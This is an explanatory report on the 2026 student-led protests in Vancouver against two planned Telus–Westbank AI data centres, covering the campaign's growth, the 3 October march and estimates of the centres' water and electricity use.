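# The student-led Vancouver protests against AI data centres, October 2026

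## What was planned for Vancouver?

On 3 October 2026, people marched in Vancouver against AI data centres as part of a day of protest in cities across Canada and the United States. Students, reportedly including some from Capilano University in North Vancouver, said that Canada's push to catch up in AI puts profit above Indigenous resources, critical minerals, fossil fuels and rivers. The grassroots group No AI Vancouver organised the march. It had planned speeches by candidates in that month's municipal election, followed by a walk to the Vancouver Art Gallery, according to the schedule in Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*.

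The local dispute was about two AI data centres planned for separate sites in Vancouver. In May, the telecommunications company Telus and the federal government had announced that Telus would open both centres and enlarge a third in Kamloops, a city in the British Columbia interior. Neither Vancouver centre was open at the time of the march, and six weeks later Telus had left both projects. The developer, Westbank, still intends to build them.

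### What an AI data centre does

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips that train or run AI models, with the power supply and cooling they need. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. Running it means using the trained model to answer people's questions. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games but which also suit the large amount of arithmetic AI requires.

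The power has to be steady because the chips work together. A big training run can link thousands of GPUs for weeks, each needing results from the others, and a power failure can erase all the work since the last saved copy. An interruption does less damage when running a finished model, but the power still has to stay on day and night because customers send questions at all hours.

Cooling matters just as much, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down or switches off. Many data centres remove this heat by evaporating water. Telus proposed closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid past the chips to carry heat away without evaporation. The plan in Vancouver was to send the heat into district heating, a shared pipe network that warms many buildings.

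The industry measures data centres in megawatts because power and cooling largely determine how much equipment they can operate, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre*. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and one megawatt drawn all year is 8,760 megawatt-hours. The Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, uses "hyperscale", which means very large, for data centres above 50 megawatts. Only the larger of the two Vancouver centres would meet that definition.

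Neither is large by the standards of neighbouring Alberta. The grid operator there set a limit of 1,200 megawatts for connecting large projects until 2028, according to the law firm BLG (2026). All three Telus sites together would come to about an eighth of that.

### The plan of 11 May

In its announcement, TELUS (2026) called the three sites a "Sovereign AI Factory cluster". Sovereign compute is computing capacity kept in Canada and under Canadian control, though people disagree about how much control the term requires. Telus already had one such centre in Rimouski, Quebec, which had opened in September 2025 and, according to the company, had sold out.

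Telus said it had secured an initial 85 megawatts from BC Hydro, the provincially owned electricity utility, and that the cluster would grow to more than 150 megawatts by 2032. The company gave a breakdown by site to The Tyee, a Vancouver news outlet, which published it in *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver* (Phan Nay, 2026).

| | Kamloops | 111 East 5th Avenue | 150 West Georgia Street |
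|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Expansion of a Telus data centre | Conversion of an office building | New building beside BC Place stadium |
| Load at full scale | 25 MW | 26 MW | 100 MW |
| GPUs at full scale | 12,500 | 13,000 | 50,000 |
| First opening date | Later in 2026 | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 2029 |
| Telus's role in December 2026 | Still expanding the site | None | None |

These look more like planning figures than engineering ones, since every site works out at exactly two kilowatts per chip. Other sources also give different figures. *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), a City of Vancouver staff report to council, gives an expected load of up to 40 megawatts at East 5th Avenue, 50% more than Telus's figure. *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), a Globe and Mail report, gives 163 megawatts for the two Vancouver sites, while Telus's breakdown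 adds up to 126. The total of about 150 megawatts is the best public figure for the cluster, but the split between the buildings is less certain than the table suggests.

The East 5th Avenue building, which Westbank calls M3, was built in 1977 in the Mount Pleasant industrial area. It housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company, for more than a decade. Westbank had planned to add three floors of offices on top, according to Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026), but dropped that plan in favour of putting servers on the office floors and in the two levels of underground parking, with a restaurant at street level.

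Daily Hive put M3's floor area at 77,000 square feet, while Nichols (2026), in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*, put it at 100,000. City staff also had trouble determining the area because Westbank had not supplied detailed floor plans. The draft by-law would allow about 89,000 square feet above ground, but staff thought the total might be nearer 125,000 once the equipment in the old parking levels was counted as floor area. Sources also differ on the number of storeys, with six in Daily Hive's articles and three above ground in the city's report.

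The West Georgia Street project is much bigger. The site holds a steam plant that heats much of downtown, and the data centre would sit on top of it. In 2020 Westbank won approval there for a 17-storey office building. The office market weakened after the pandemic, so the developer switched to a hotel and apartment tower with a data centre in its base. Early in 2026 it changed the plan again, to a ten-storey building used only as a data centre. Nichols put its size at 400,000 square feet.

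This site accounted for about two-thirds of the cluster's planned power and was the least advanced. Westbank had applied to rezone M3 in September 2025 but, as of late July 2026, had not filed an application for the new West Georgia design, according to Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election*.

iNFOnews reported that Telus already ran a data centre in Kamloops, connected to BC Hydro's grid and Telus's own fibre network, and could convert it faster than it could build a new one.

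### Who does what

Under the May plan, Telus would develop the two Vancouver centres jointly with Westbank, equip them with chips from the American company Nvidia, and provide computing capacity to businesses, researchers and governments. Westbank provided the properties and made the zoning application. Its other partner in the West Georgia project was Allied Properties, a real estate investment trust.

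*Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement* (Phan Nay, 2026) notes that Westbank also owns part of Creative Energy, the private utility that runs the downtown steam plant. Westbank would therefore have a stake in both the West Georgia Street building that gives off the heat and the company that takes it. Creative Energy serves more than 200 buildings through 14 kilometres of pipe. Its president, Kieran McConnell, told Phan Nay that the heat would replace natural gas the plant burns today. McConnell also acknowledged that in "extreme scenarios" the network could not absorb all the heat, and some would have to be released through conventional cooling.

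The city council decides whether to rezone the Mount Pleasant site, where current rules do not allow a data centre. The city also owns the False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility, which heats 47 buildings and would receive the waste heat from M3. Staff recommended approval with conditions. Before the rezoning can proceed, Westbank must satisfy the city's head of engineering that it has a workable way to deliver the heat. Westbank must also pay for the equipment.

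BC Hydro supplies the power, and the province decides how much of it data centres may have. In January the Government of British Columbia (2026) opened a competition for electricity among AI and data-centre projects. The government's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* requires BC Hydro to use such a competition to choose among projects of 10 megawatts or more. According to BLG, 300 megawatts are available for AI and 100 for conventional data centres, with a maximum of 145 for any one project. BLG expects these limits to constrain the industry's growth in the province.

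Telus did not have to compete for its first 85 megawatts because it had already secured them. Susie Rieder, a BC Hydro spokesperson, told Phan Nay that any supply beyond that was not guaranteed and that future expansions would probably have to compete for it. To reach the 150 megawatts in the May announcement, Telus still needed to secure another 65, more than a fifth of the power the province has set aside for AI.

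The federal government had not yet committed or distributed any funding for the "proposed" project, according to its release of 11 May (Government of Canada, 2026). It was working through non-binding memoranda of understanding, which set out what the parties intend without obliging either to pay or build. Press coverage could suggest a firmer commitment. meadowlakeNOW's *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026), a Canadian Press report, described the plan as a "major investment" whose risks the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, acknowledged, and Nichols's headline calls the centres "government-backed". Solomon's office was also entering discussions with the proponents of about 160 other projects, Phan Nay reported. In November, according to Galea and Castaldo, the terms of the Telus memorandum were still not final. The federal government had publicly associated itself with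 the plan and provided a minister for the launch, and had left open the possibility of funding it later.

### What has changed since May

The Mount Pleasant date was the first to slip. In July the council reversed its decision to hold a public hearing on M3 that month, which pushed the rezoning past the October election. The schedule for opening at the end of 2026 had always been tight, because Westbank still needed the zoning, the heat study, a development permit and a building permit. In mid-November it was still waiting for the zoning, so M3 will not open as a data centre in 2026.

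On 14 November Daily Hive reported that Telus, the main partner, had "decided not to proceed" with either Vancouver centre. The company gave no public reason. An unnamed source told Galea and Castaldo that a lack of local support had caused Telus to reconsider, but its leadership had also changed. Darren Entwistle, the chief executive who announced the plan, retired at the end of June. His approach to some of the projects involved buying the costly chips outright, and some analysts worried that the chips would go out of date. His successor, Victor Dodig, has been selling assets and looking at cheaper ways into the business, such as connecting other developers' data centres to Telus's fibre or providing building shells with power already secured.

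Telus is staying in Kamloops, where it now plans to reach 20 megawatts by the end of 2028. The 25 megawatts in the May plan described the site at full scale, so the new figure is not necessarily a cut. Telus is also looking for other partners and locations in the province.

Westbank told Nichols that it was going ahead with both Vancouver projects as planned and had already chosen new Canadian partners who "will meet sovereignty requirements". It promised to name them in the coming months. Neither centre had a new timetable on 16 November, when Jäger (2026) covered the withdrawal in *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver*. By 24 November the city was also considering stricter rules for new AI data centres, according to MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* (2026).

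Financing may be as hard to get as permission, at least downtown. Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty* reports that Allied Properties owed about $4.08 billion at the end of September. In the autumn, according to the same article, Allied cut its payments to investors by 90 per cent and reported another delay in recovering money tied to a downtown Vancouver project. The electricity supply is also uncertain for whoever replaces Telus, which announced the 85 megawatts for a cluster that included Kamloops. If the Vancouver share does not pass to Westbank's new partners, they will have to bid for power under the provincial rules like any other newcomer.

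## How did the campaign grow between May and September 2026?

The campaign began with Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old who had never been to a protest. He had been following the spread of data centres in the United States when he learned of the plans for Vancouver. He told the Martlet, a student newspaper in Victoria, that he decided "if no one else was going to do it, someone had to" (Fishman, 2026, *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver*). He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up posters, posted on Instagram and called a march for 23 May, twelve days after Telus's announcement.

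Buchannon and Gupta (2026) describe LaRocque as a university student in their article for the newsletter Vancity Lookout, *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre*. Neither they nor Fishman names the university, so his enrolment does not link the campaign to Capilano or any other campus.

No AI Vancouver grew out of the Instagram page. LaRocque founded it as a "one-man organizing team", according to The Breach's *Inside the rising country wide movement against AI data centres*. By late August he put the team at 300 to 400 people, though his figure may include anyone who had offered to help. "Student-led" describes how the campaign started better than how it later ran, because not all the organisers were students or teenagers. Guerric Haché, who is 36, went to the first march as a participant and was speaking for the group by late June.

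### Two marches and a rally

On 23 May people gathered at Waterfront Station, walked down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island, and then continued to City Hall. Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) had listed Granville Island as the end of the route. At City Hall the crowd heard LaRocque, BC Green Party leader Emily Lowan, and Solomon Yi-Kieran, a council candidate for the Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), a left-wing municipal party.

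Estimates of the turnout run from 300 to 750, all without a stated method, and about 500 seems the safest figure. Phan Nay put it at about 500 in The Tyee. Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026) gives 750 without a source. Haché, trying to be conservative, guessed at least 300 and perhaps over 400 in *Yesterday I attended the first major protest against AI data centres*, posted the next day under the name guerrichache. By July, No AI Vancouver's estimate had risen to between 500 and 700, the range Lowan also gave.

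LaRocque's main argument for stopping construction was the centres' water use. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority, had brought in Stage 2 water restrictions on 1 May, which ban all lawn watering. The campaign made water its issue before it had a reliable figure for how much the centres would use. LaRocque calculated that they would use over 1,400 litres a day if each of 60,000 GPUs answered one prompt daily, an odd assumption because a GPU running a trained model can answer far more than that. *STOP the Vancouver AI Data Centre from being built*, a petition that Surrey resident Grace Barrett had started on 12 May, gave a figure of 55,000 to 70,000 litres a day for a single centre.

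The march seems to have brought the petition many more signatures. No AI Vancouver was sharing the link, and Daily Hive counted just over 1,400 signatures on 22 May, the day before the march. Three days later, Barrett (2026) reported more than 6,500 in *STAGE TWO*, an update to signatories. The total was near 14,000 by 22 June and above 17,000 a month after that. The total is a poor measure of opinion within Vancouver because anyone could sign, and Barrett's text was also addressed to families in Surrey, Burnaby and Richmond.

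The second march, on 27 June, went from the Vancouver Art Gallery over the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. Metro Vancouver had by then moved to Stage 3 water restrictions. Before the march, Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) quoted a release from No AI Vancouver. The release first complained that AI companies had built their products on the "blatant theft" of artists' copyrighted work, and it also raised concerns about the water supply and the electrical grid. LaRocque told Buchannon and Gupta that the group wanted construction to halt until people better understood the long-term effects.

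Phan Nay estimated the June crowd at nearly 1,000 and the organisers estimated 1,000 to 1,200, while BTW Media's *Hundreds march against Telus AI data centres in Vancouver* gave no more precise figure. Phan Nay and the organisers had also estimated the May crowd, and on either set of figures attendance roughly doubled in five weeks. Growth would be only about a third if Phan Nay's June figure were compared with Daily Hive's 750 for May, but those two estimates were made in different ways.

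The June march was also part of a national day of action. Haché told Vancity Lookout that groups in 13 other cities, from British Columbia to New Brunswick, had coordinated protests for the same day. Local campaigns had already begun to share methods. According to The Breach, organisers from several communities talked in a common group chat, and a dozen cities were running campaigns on a website that Nick Tsergas, a health journalist in Hamilton, Ontario, had first built for his own city. Hamilton also set a precedent three days before the marches, when its council advanced a one-year moratorium on approvals after 1,688 residents sent in comments.

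No AI Vancouver planned a rally for 26 July that would stay at the Art Gallery. Haché explained in Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (2026) that the group wanted time to connect participants with one another as it turned towards the October election. Staying in one place would also avoid disrupting drivers. The stated aim was to show "a concrete electoral risk" to politicians who would not commit to a pause. Daily Hive expected hundreds of people, but the turnout is unclear. Lowan told Fishman in August that attendance had kept growing since the first protest, which would mean more people came in July than in June, but she gave no figure and had spoken at the protests herself.

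Smaller events kept the campaign going between the large ones. More than 100 people came to a meeting at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver on 8 July, and The Georgia Straight's *AI Data Centre Town Hall* (2026) lists a free evening for researchers and residents at the Japanese Hall on 8 August. LaRocque said his group was also asking every election candidate where they stood on AI.

### Who joined, and why

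Haché talked to people in the crowd in May and ranked their concerns. The social and cultural effects of AI, such as misinformation and damage to the arts, came first. The environment came second, and third was why money and space were going to data centres instead of housing or health care. One participant's impressions are thin evidence, but reporters heard similar concerns. People at the march told The North Star that they feared job losses, surveillance and a decline in human creativity as well as environmental harm (*Proposed Telus AI infrastructure*, 2026). James Choi, a recent college graduate, expected AI to eliminate entry-level jobs. CTV News saw signs attacking "AI slop" and water use, according to CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026).

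People living near the Mount Pleasant site objected to the building itself. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks away, told Vancity Lookout that many of her neighbours had no air conditioning and opened their windows to cool their homes, so waste heat and fan noise would be hard to escape in summer. Another resident, who works in the tech industry, had learned of the proposal from a city sign and thought the two-week comment period was too short.

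Many neighbours had not realised that the application was for an AI data centre. The city's notices called it "Bulk Data Storage", and Haché said nothing in them suggested a large rise in electricity use or a need for cooling. The city replied that this is the established zoning category, that zoning does not distinguish between kinds of data, and that details such as power, noise and water normally come up later, at the development permit stage. The city may well have followed its procedure, but that procedure means neighbours have to comment on a rezoning before they know the plans for power and cooling.

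Phan Nay (2026) reported in *‘We Want a Role’* that the city had received 579 submissions on the site by July, some in favour. The objections the City of Vancouver published vary in quality. One Mount Pleasant resident went through the staff documents and asked what would happen to the recycled heat in warm months, a fair question about a heating network. Others applied the worst reports from the United States directly to Vancouver. One letter warned of water use equal to that of a whole city like Vancouver, far more than a closed-loop centre of this size would use. Sean Orr, COPE's only councillor at the marches, was more careful. He told CTV News that he knew these centres were different from the big American ones, but he questioned whether they were the best use of scarce land.

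Organised labour joined the campaign through the Canadian Animation Guild, whose president, Eddy Pedreira, had fought for protections against AI in his own workplace. He was listed as a speaker for the June march and told the Russian Hall meeting that AI "can be stopped" by the united power of workers. Parents also became involved, over the use of AI in schools. Late in the spring, the Vancouver School Board had given students aged 13 and over accounts for Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. Hyslop (2026), in *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?*, found that most people had not known about the plan. Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces wanted a one-year pause on the accounts, and its members were due to speak at the July rally.

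Blocking two data centres in Vancouver would do little for either group directly, because animation studios and schools can use AI that runs on servers anywhere. Cameron Caughlin, an art student who organises in Alberta, answered this in The Breach by arguing that generative AI and data centres cannot be separated, because every use of the technology becomes an excuse to build more data centres. Haché gave Daily Hive a more political reason, calling the projects "a local, tangible symbol" of decisions that distant executives and politicians had made without asking anyone. That explains the breadth of the coalition better than concern about water does, since people worried about cheating in schools and people worried about fan noise could object to the same announcement.

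The campaign also had public sympathy. In a 2026 Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 British Columbians, 65 per cent thought AI's potential risks outweighed its benefits, up from 56 per cent in 2024. Even Kris Krüg, who runs a local AI industry network and does not oppose the centres, called the dispute "an anti-blank-cheque story" and told Phan Nay that objectors had valid concerns.

COPE was the party most closely involved. Yi-Kieran said it had been the first to call for a moratorium, and it sent speakers to the marches and ran town halls. Posters of its mayoral candidate, Stephanie Allen, lined the walls of the Russian Hall meeting where Alex Carson of No AI Vancouver spoke, though Phan Nay does not report who convened it. COPE also had a petition, separate from Barrett's, which called for a moratorium and clearer estimates of the environmental impact. It had more than 8,000 signatures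 on 10 July and was close to its goal of 10,000 in late August. Many people probably signed both petitions, so the totals cannot be added. COPE was also recruiting from the campaign. It put its petition on a website called Evict Ken Sim, after the mayor it hoped to unseat, and marchers had chanted the same words in May.

Lowan's BC Greens, who sit in the provincial legislature, wanted a moratorium across British Columbia. The Green Party of Vancouver, a separate municipal party, shared many of the concerns but told Hyslop in August that it had no official position yet. By then TEAM for a Livable Vancouver, another municipal party, had joined COPE in supporting a moratorium.

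### A pause or no AI at all

Nearly everyone with a formal role in the campaign asked for a pause, but they differed on what it should cover and what would end it.

| | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett's petition | The centre planned for Vancouver | For good |
| LaRocque | Construction of the centres | People better understand the long-term effects |
| Haché | Hyperscale development | A proper regulatory framework is in place |
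| COPE | All new AI data centres in the city | Rules protect residents and the environment |
| BC Greens | Data-centre construction in the province | Governments understand and regulate the risks |

A good study could satisfy LaRocque's condition, while Haché's would need new rules. As worded, Haché's hyperscale pause would also miss the only project with a rezoning application before the council, because the Mount Pleasant centre falls below the 50-megawatt threshold. Yi-Kieran set the strictest condition, telling Phan Nay that the pause should last until all levels of government had rules to protect the environment, privacy, jobs and household bills. No city council can bring that about alone, so such a pause could last for years.

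Others in the crowd had no interest in conditions. "I hate AI," a marcher named Kiana told Phan Nay in June. "There's nothing good about it." Carson told the Russian Hall meeting that people saw "a threat to our very humanity". Spring Magazine's *AI for no one*, a socialist article backing the June march, acknowledged that AI is useful for live translation and assistive technology but gave more weight to the dangers of surveillance and automation. It also warned that rezoning would displace low-income tenants, although the two sites hold an office building and a steam plant.

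The written objections divide in a similar way. One resident told the council that the country did not need AI data centres because AI did more harm than good, while another asked only that governments finish writing the laws before anyone built. A third listed job losses, cheating in schools and AI-induced psychosis, which sounds like a case against the technology, but asked for a pause until legislation could limit the harm. Many others may have taken a similar position. A moratorium suited both people who wanted rules and people who wanted no AI, because it would stop construction and let them postpone the argument about what came next.

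Jäger (2026) reported in *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres* that COPE presented an AI platform on 10 September. It called for the moratorium and for people in power at city hall to disclose "significant AI use". Orr had drafted a motion for a policy on how councillors and staff may use AI, with privacy safeguards and consequences for elected officials who broke the rules. He assumed that they would keep using it, saying "AI is here."

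## What happened on 3 October, and what part did Capilano University students play?

The 3 October programme from No AI Vancouver is public, but accounts of the march from the press, the police or the organisers are hard to find. Local broadcasters may have covered it, as CTV did in May. The available accounts don't include the speakers' names or a crowd count, and they contain no evidence that Capilano University students organised the march or walked in it as a group.

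### The plan for the day

No AI Vancouver posted its schedule two days before the protest, and Ecosocialists Vancouver republished it. An "art jam" at Jonathan Rogers Park, where people could make signs, was to start at 10 a.m., followed by speeches from municipal candidates at noon. The march would leave at 1 p.m. and reach the Vancouver Art Gallery at 3 p.m. The group asked volunteers to come at 11 a.m. and promised a low-sensory tent for anyone who needed a break from the crowd.

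The park is in Mount Pleasant, a few blocks from the office building that Westbank wants to convert. It is also close to City Hall. The June march went from the gallery to City Hall, and the October plan roughly reversed that route.

The election was two weeks away, on 17 October. LaRocque had told the Martlet that the council's delay of the Mount Pleasant hearing turned data centres into an election issue, and Yi-Kieran had told Phan Nay that parties needed to make their positions clear before the vote. The hour set aside for speeches gave candidates a chance to state their positions to people who were likely to vote on the issue. The schedule did not name the candidates, and it is not clear who spoke. COPE's candidates would have been the obvious choice, since the party had sent speakers to the earlier marches.

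### Turnout

The claim that thousands of people marched has no traceable source, and there is no official or press count to check it against. A crowd that size would be at least twice as large as the June march, which Phan Nay put at nearly 1,000 people.

Thousands could have turned out, since a march just before an election, on a day when other cities were also protesting, might well draw more people. The figure might also have started as an estimate for all the cities together, which would be easier to believe. Until someone produces a count, "thousands" is best treated as a rumour.

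### The Capilano students

The evidence for a Capilano contingent is no better. The No AI Vancouver schedule was an open invitation and mentioned no university or student group.

The student newspaper, the Capilano Courier (2026), is the most likely place to find a report of the march. Its front page at the start of December had stories on tuition increases, budget cuts and bears on the North Shore, but nothing on the march. This is only weak evidence that the paper didn't cover it, because the march was two months old by then and any report would probably have moved off the front page.

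Some Capilano students may well have been there. The campus is across Burrard Inlet from downtown, and The North Star had reported strong support from young locals at the May march. But attending is a much smaller role than organising or speaking, and calling 3 October a Capilano protest would go well beyond the evidence.

### The charge of profit

It is also unclear who said that Canada's push to catch up in AI puts profit above Indigenous resources, critical minerals, fossil fuels and rivers. No available speech, sign or leaflet from the Vancouver march contains the full list. The list may be someone's summary of several complaints.

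The part about profit does have a clear history in Vancouver. In May, marchers carried signs against the corporate interests behind AI, according to CP24. When COPE presented its AI platform in September, Yi-Kieran said that local communities would bear the costs of the data centres "while tech bros and CEOs rake in the profits", Jäger reported. That complaint does not mention Indigenous resources or mining.

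The closest match for the rest comes from Edmonton, where Elder Taz Bouchier told a rally that same weekend that people lost sight of the value of water "when money came into play" (Appel, 2026, *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights*). Minerals and fossil fuels are harder to match.

The full charge makes more sense as a criticism of national policy than of the two Vancouver buildings. Neither building would stand on a river or a mine, so any connection would have to come from the power supply, the manufacture of the chips, or the wider build-up they are part of.

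### Protests in other cities

No AI Vancouver called 3 October the "International Day of Protest Against AI". The Carillon, the student newspaper at the University of Regina in Saskatchewan, called it the "National Day of Protest against AI data centres" and reported demonstrations in cities across Canada and the United States (Chiong, 2026, *Community rallies against the AI data centre*).

One name describes a protest against AI itself, the other a protest against data centres only, and the same difference had appeared in the Vancouver campaign. The use of two names suggests a loose alliance of local groups more than a single organisation giving instructions, although it is not clear who first proposed the date. Many of the Canadian groups had their own project to oppose. According to a Council of Canadians toolkit cited by Vancity Lookout, Canada had five hyperscale data centres in operation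 and at least 96 more in development.

The Edmonton rally, which drew more than 100 people, may also have taken place on 3 October. Appel's article gives the date as 4 October, but a photo caption in MBC Radio's version of the article gives it as 3 October.

In Regina, protesters gathered in front of city hall and marched around downtown. They opposed a hyperscale AI data centre already under construction and wanted more openness about it. On 15 September, Carla Beck, leader of the opposition Saskatchewan New Democratic Party, had launched an online petition to pause construction. *AI data centre expansion faces growing opposition* (Chiong, 2026) reports that Beck complained that the Saskatchewan Party government had not consulted local residents, and puts the investment at $52 billion.

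In one respect, Vancouver's protesters had an easier task than Regina's, who were trying to stop work that had begun. Vancouver's council had not yet approved the Mount Pleasant conversion.

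## How much water and electricity would the centres use?

According to Telus's figures, the two Vancouver centres would use about as much water as 180 households. The whole cluster, including Kamloops, would use about as much electricity as 130,000 households. The campaign began over water, but electricity is the much larger demand. The water estimate depends on how the buildings would get rid of their heat in summer, which Telus has not made clear publicly.

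Westbank's former partner made these estimates. They remain the best guide because Westbank says it is going ahead as planned, but its new partner could choose different equipment. Independent figures may come later. In July, Councillor Lucy Maloney proposed that applicants pay for a third-party assessment of water use, emissions, noise and heat before the city approves a data centre. *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure* (Maloney, 2026) also suggested a special business licence that would make operators publish their water and power use every year. The council voted unanimously in November to "address the risks" (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*).

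### How the cooling works

In evaporative cooling, water picks up heat from the servers and flows to a cooling tower, usually on the roof. Fans blow air through the warm water and some of it evaporates. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat from the water left behind. The cooled water returns to the servers, and the operator replaces what has been lost. The method is popular because it needs little electricity, but it uses up water whenever it runs.

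Telus planned a closed cooling loop that would bring liquid directly to the chips, according to BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code*. In a typical system, coolant absorbs heat as it runs through metal plates pressed against the chips. It then passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a second circuit without mixing the two liquids, and returns to the chips. The first circuit is sealed, so it needs very little new liquid.

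The heat still has to leave the building. The second circuit can carry it to a district heating network or to dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and use no water. It can also feed an ordinary cooling tower, which evaporates water. A "closed-loop" centre may therefore still use water for cooling, because the term describes only the plumbing around the chips.

"Traditional data centre" is also a vague baseline. As the City of Burlington's *Data Centres* points out, not every design uses municipal water for cooling. The engineering firm Smith + Andersen (2026) describes an 8-megawatt data centre in a converted downtown Vancouver building that has air-cooled chillers, refrigeration machines that blow their heat into the outside air. Such a centre needs more electricity for cooling but hardly any water. Telus's 90 per cent saving is relative to evaporative cooling, which a Vancouver developer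 might not have chosen anyway.

### Testing the water figures

Telus told Phan Nay that the Vancouver centres would use 90 per cent less water than traditional ones and save about 300 million litres a year at full scale. Those figures imply that traditional centres would use about 333 million litres a year and the Vancouver centres about 33 million. This matches the "more than 33 million litres" in Phan Nay's article, but that number follows from Telus's other two, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

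The estimate of the centres' water use may also be a minimum, because it assumes a 90 per cent reduction. iNFOnews reported a reduction of "up to" 90 per cent, and Daily Hive called 90 per cent a target. If the reduction were 80 per cent, the centres would use twice as much water, about 67 million litres.

The two centres' 33 million litres a year is about 90,000 litres a day. A household in the region uses very roughly 500 litres a day, so the centres would use about as much as 180 households. Metro Vancouver supplies around a billion litres a day, and the centres would take less than 0.01 per cent of that. Even the traditional centre in Telus's comparison would take less than 0.1 per cent.

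American figures are much higher. The environmental law group Earthjustice, cited in a Daily Hive article on the opposition in Vancouver, gives a range of one to five million gallons a day for data centres, which is 40 to 200 times Telus's estimate for both Vancouver buildings. In Alberta, the ecologist Brad Stelfox warned the provincial utilities regulator of water scarcity in communities near data centres, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Think tank warns of costs of gas-powered data centres* (2026). The American and Albertan projects are larger, so neither the figures nor the warning can easily be applied to Vancouver.

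LaRocque's early estimate of 1,400 litres a day was far too low, at about a sixty-fifth of what Telus's own numbers imply. Its rate of about 23 millilitres per prompt is reasonable, since a 2023 study that Phan Nay cites implies 10 to 50 millilitres, but it counts only one prompt per chip per day. The figure in Barrett's petition was closer.

Chuck Wright, who lives two blocks from one of the sites, told Phan Nay at the June march that the centres' water use worried him, especially under the Stage 3 restrictions. Yi-Kieran said that even if Telus's figures were right, it was "not really fair" for a data centre to take 33 million litres in a drought. That objection is about fairness, so the small quantity doesn't refute it. People who have had to stop watering their lawns can reasonably ask why a new industrial customer should get any water. But the centres were not running in 2026, and if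 they had been, their 90,000 litres a day would have made no noticeable difference to the restrictions.

Water use could be much higher on a hot day. At full load, the two Vancouver centres would draw 126 megawatts and give off nearly all of it as heat. To remove that heat, cooling towers would have to evaporate about 4.5 million litres a day, which is 50 times the daily average on Telus's figures and as much as 9,000 households use. Over a year, they would need about 1.6 billion litres. Telus's baseline of 333 million litres is only a fifth of that, so the company doesn't seem to have exaggerated its saving by choosing a comparison that uses an unusually large amount of water. The baseline would suit a centre that cooled with outside air for most of the year and evaporated water only in warm weather.

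By the same calculation, evaporating 33 million litres of water could remove about 2 per cent of the two centres' yearly heat, or roughly one week's output at full load. Telus's figure can therefore be right only if almost all the heat goes into the heating networks or leaves through dry cooling equipment.

Telus also planned to use recycled water from BC Place stadium, and BetaKit reported that the company was considering using rainwater. Either could reduce the demand for drinking water. Vancouver's summers are dry, though, so the centre would have to store rain from the wetter months for when it needed water most.

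City documents provide only a partial check. The City of Vancouver staff report on the Mount Pleasant site says that the building by-law has rules on recirculating cooling water, and that the project doesn't need a larger water main. The conclusion about the main is based on an engineering firm's January 2025 figures for domestic use and firefighting. It shows that the existing pipe can carry those flows, but it doesn't give the centre's yearly water consumption.

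### Electricity

A constant load of 150 megawatts comes to about 1.3 terawatt-hours (1.3 million megawatt-hours) a year. BC Hydro sells about 55 terawatt-hours a year in the province, so the cluster would add a little over 2 per cent to that. The table uses Telus's load for each site and assumes a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a round figure for British Columbia.

| | Full load | Electricity in a year | Equivalent households |
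|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops | 25 MW | 0.22 TWh | 22,000 |
| 111 East 5th Avenue | 26 MW | 0.23 TWh | 23,000 |
| 150 West Georgia Street | 100 MW | 0.88 TWh | 88,000 |
| All three | about 150 MW | 1.3 TWh | about 130,000 |

Kamloops would account for one-sixth of the total electricity use, and neither the marches nor the city council could stop the development there. The Vancouver buildings would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year. These are upper estimates, because data centres rarely run at full load all year.

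BC Hydro expects the province to need up to 9,700 gigawatt-hours more electricity each year by 2035, according to Phan Nay. The cluster's three buildings would account for about 14 per cent of that increase at full load. Kris Krüg, the head of the local AI industry network, told The Tyee (2026) that AI is "actually heavy industry now", and the comparison is fair for electricity use.

The load at East 5th Avenue is especially uncertain. *Vancouver Urban Data Centre*, the property firm CBRE's brochure for prospective tenants, lists 3 megawatts from January 2025 and 13 by the end of 2027, with an option to reach 16. Telus later said 26, and the rezoning application gave up to 40. At 40 megawatts, more than twice the brochure's maximum, the building would use as much electricity as 35,000 households. BC Hydro could clarify the figure, but its spokesperson, Susie Rieder, told Phan Nay that each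 site's power use was "commercially sensitive".

Telus's efficiency claim changed between its announcement and its reply to the May march. In the announcement, Telus said the cooling system would use 80 per cent less energy than a traditional data centre's. Two weeks later, Daily Hive reported the company's claim as 80 per cent more energy-efficient overall. The second claim is much bigger, because most of a data centre's electricity goes to the chips. If a traditional centre uses 30 units of electricity on cooling for every 100 on computing, cutting the 30 to 6 would reduce the total from 130 to 106, or by about 18 per cent. LaRocque told Daily Hive that Telus had promised 90 per cent less energy, apparently confusing energy with water.

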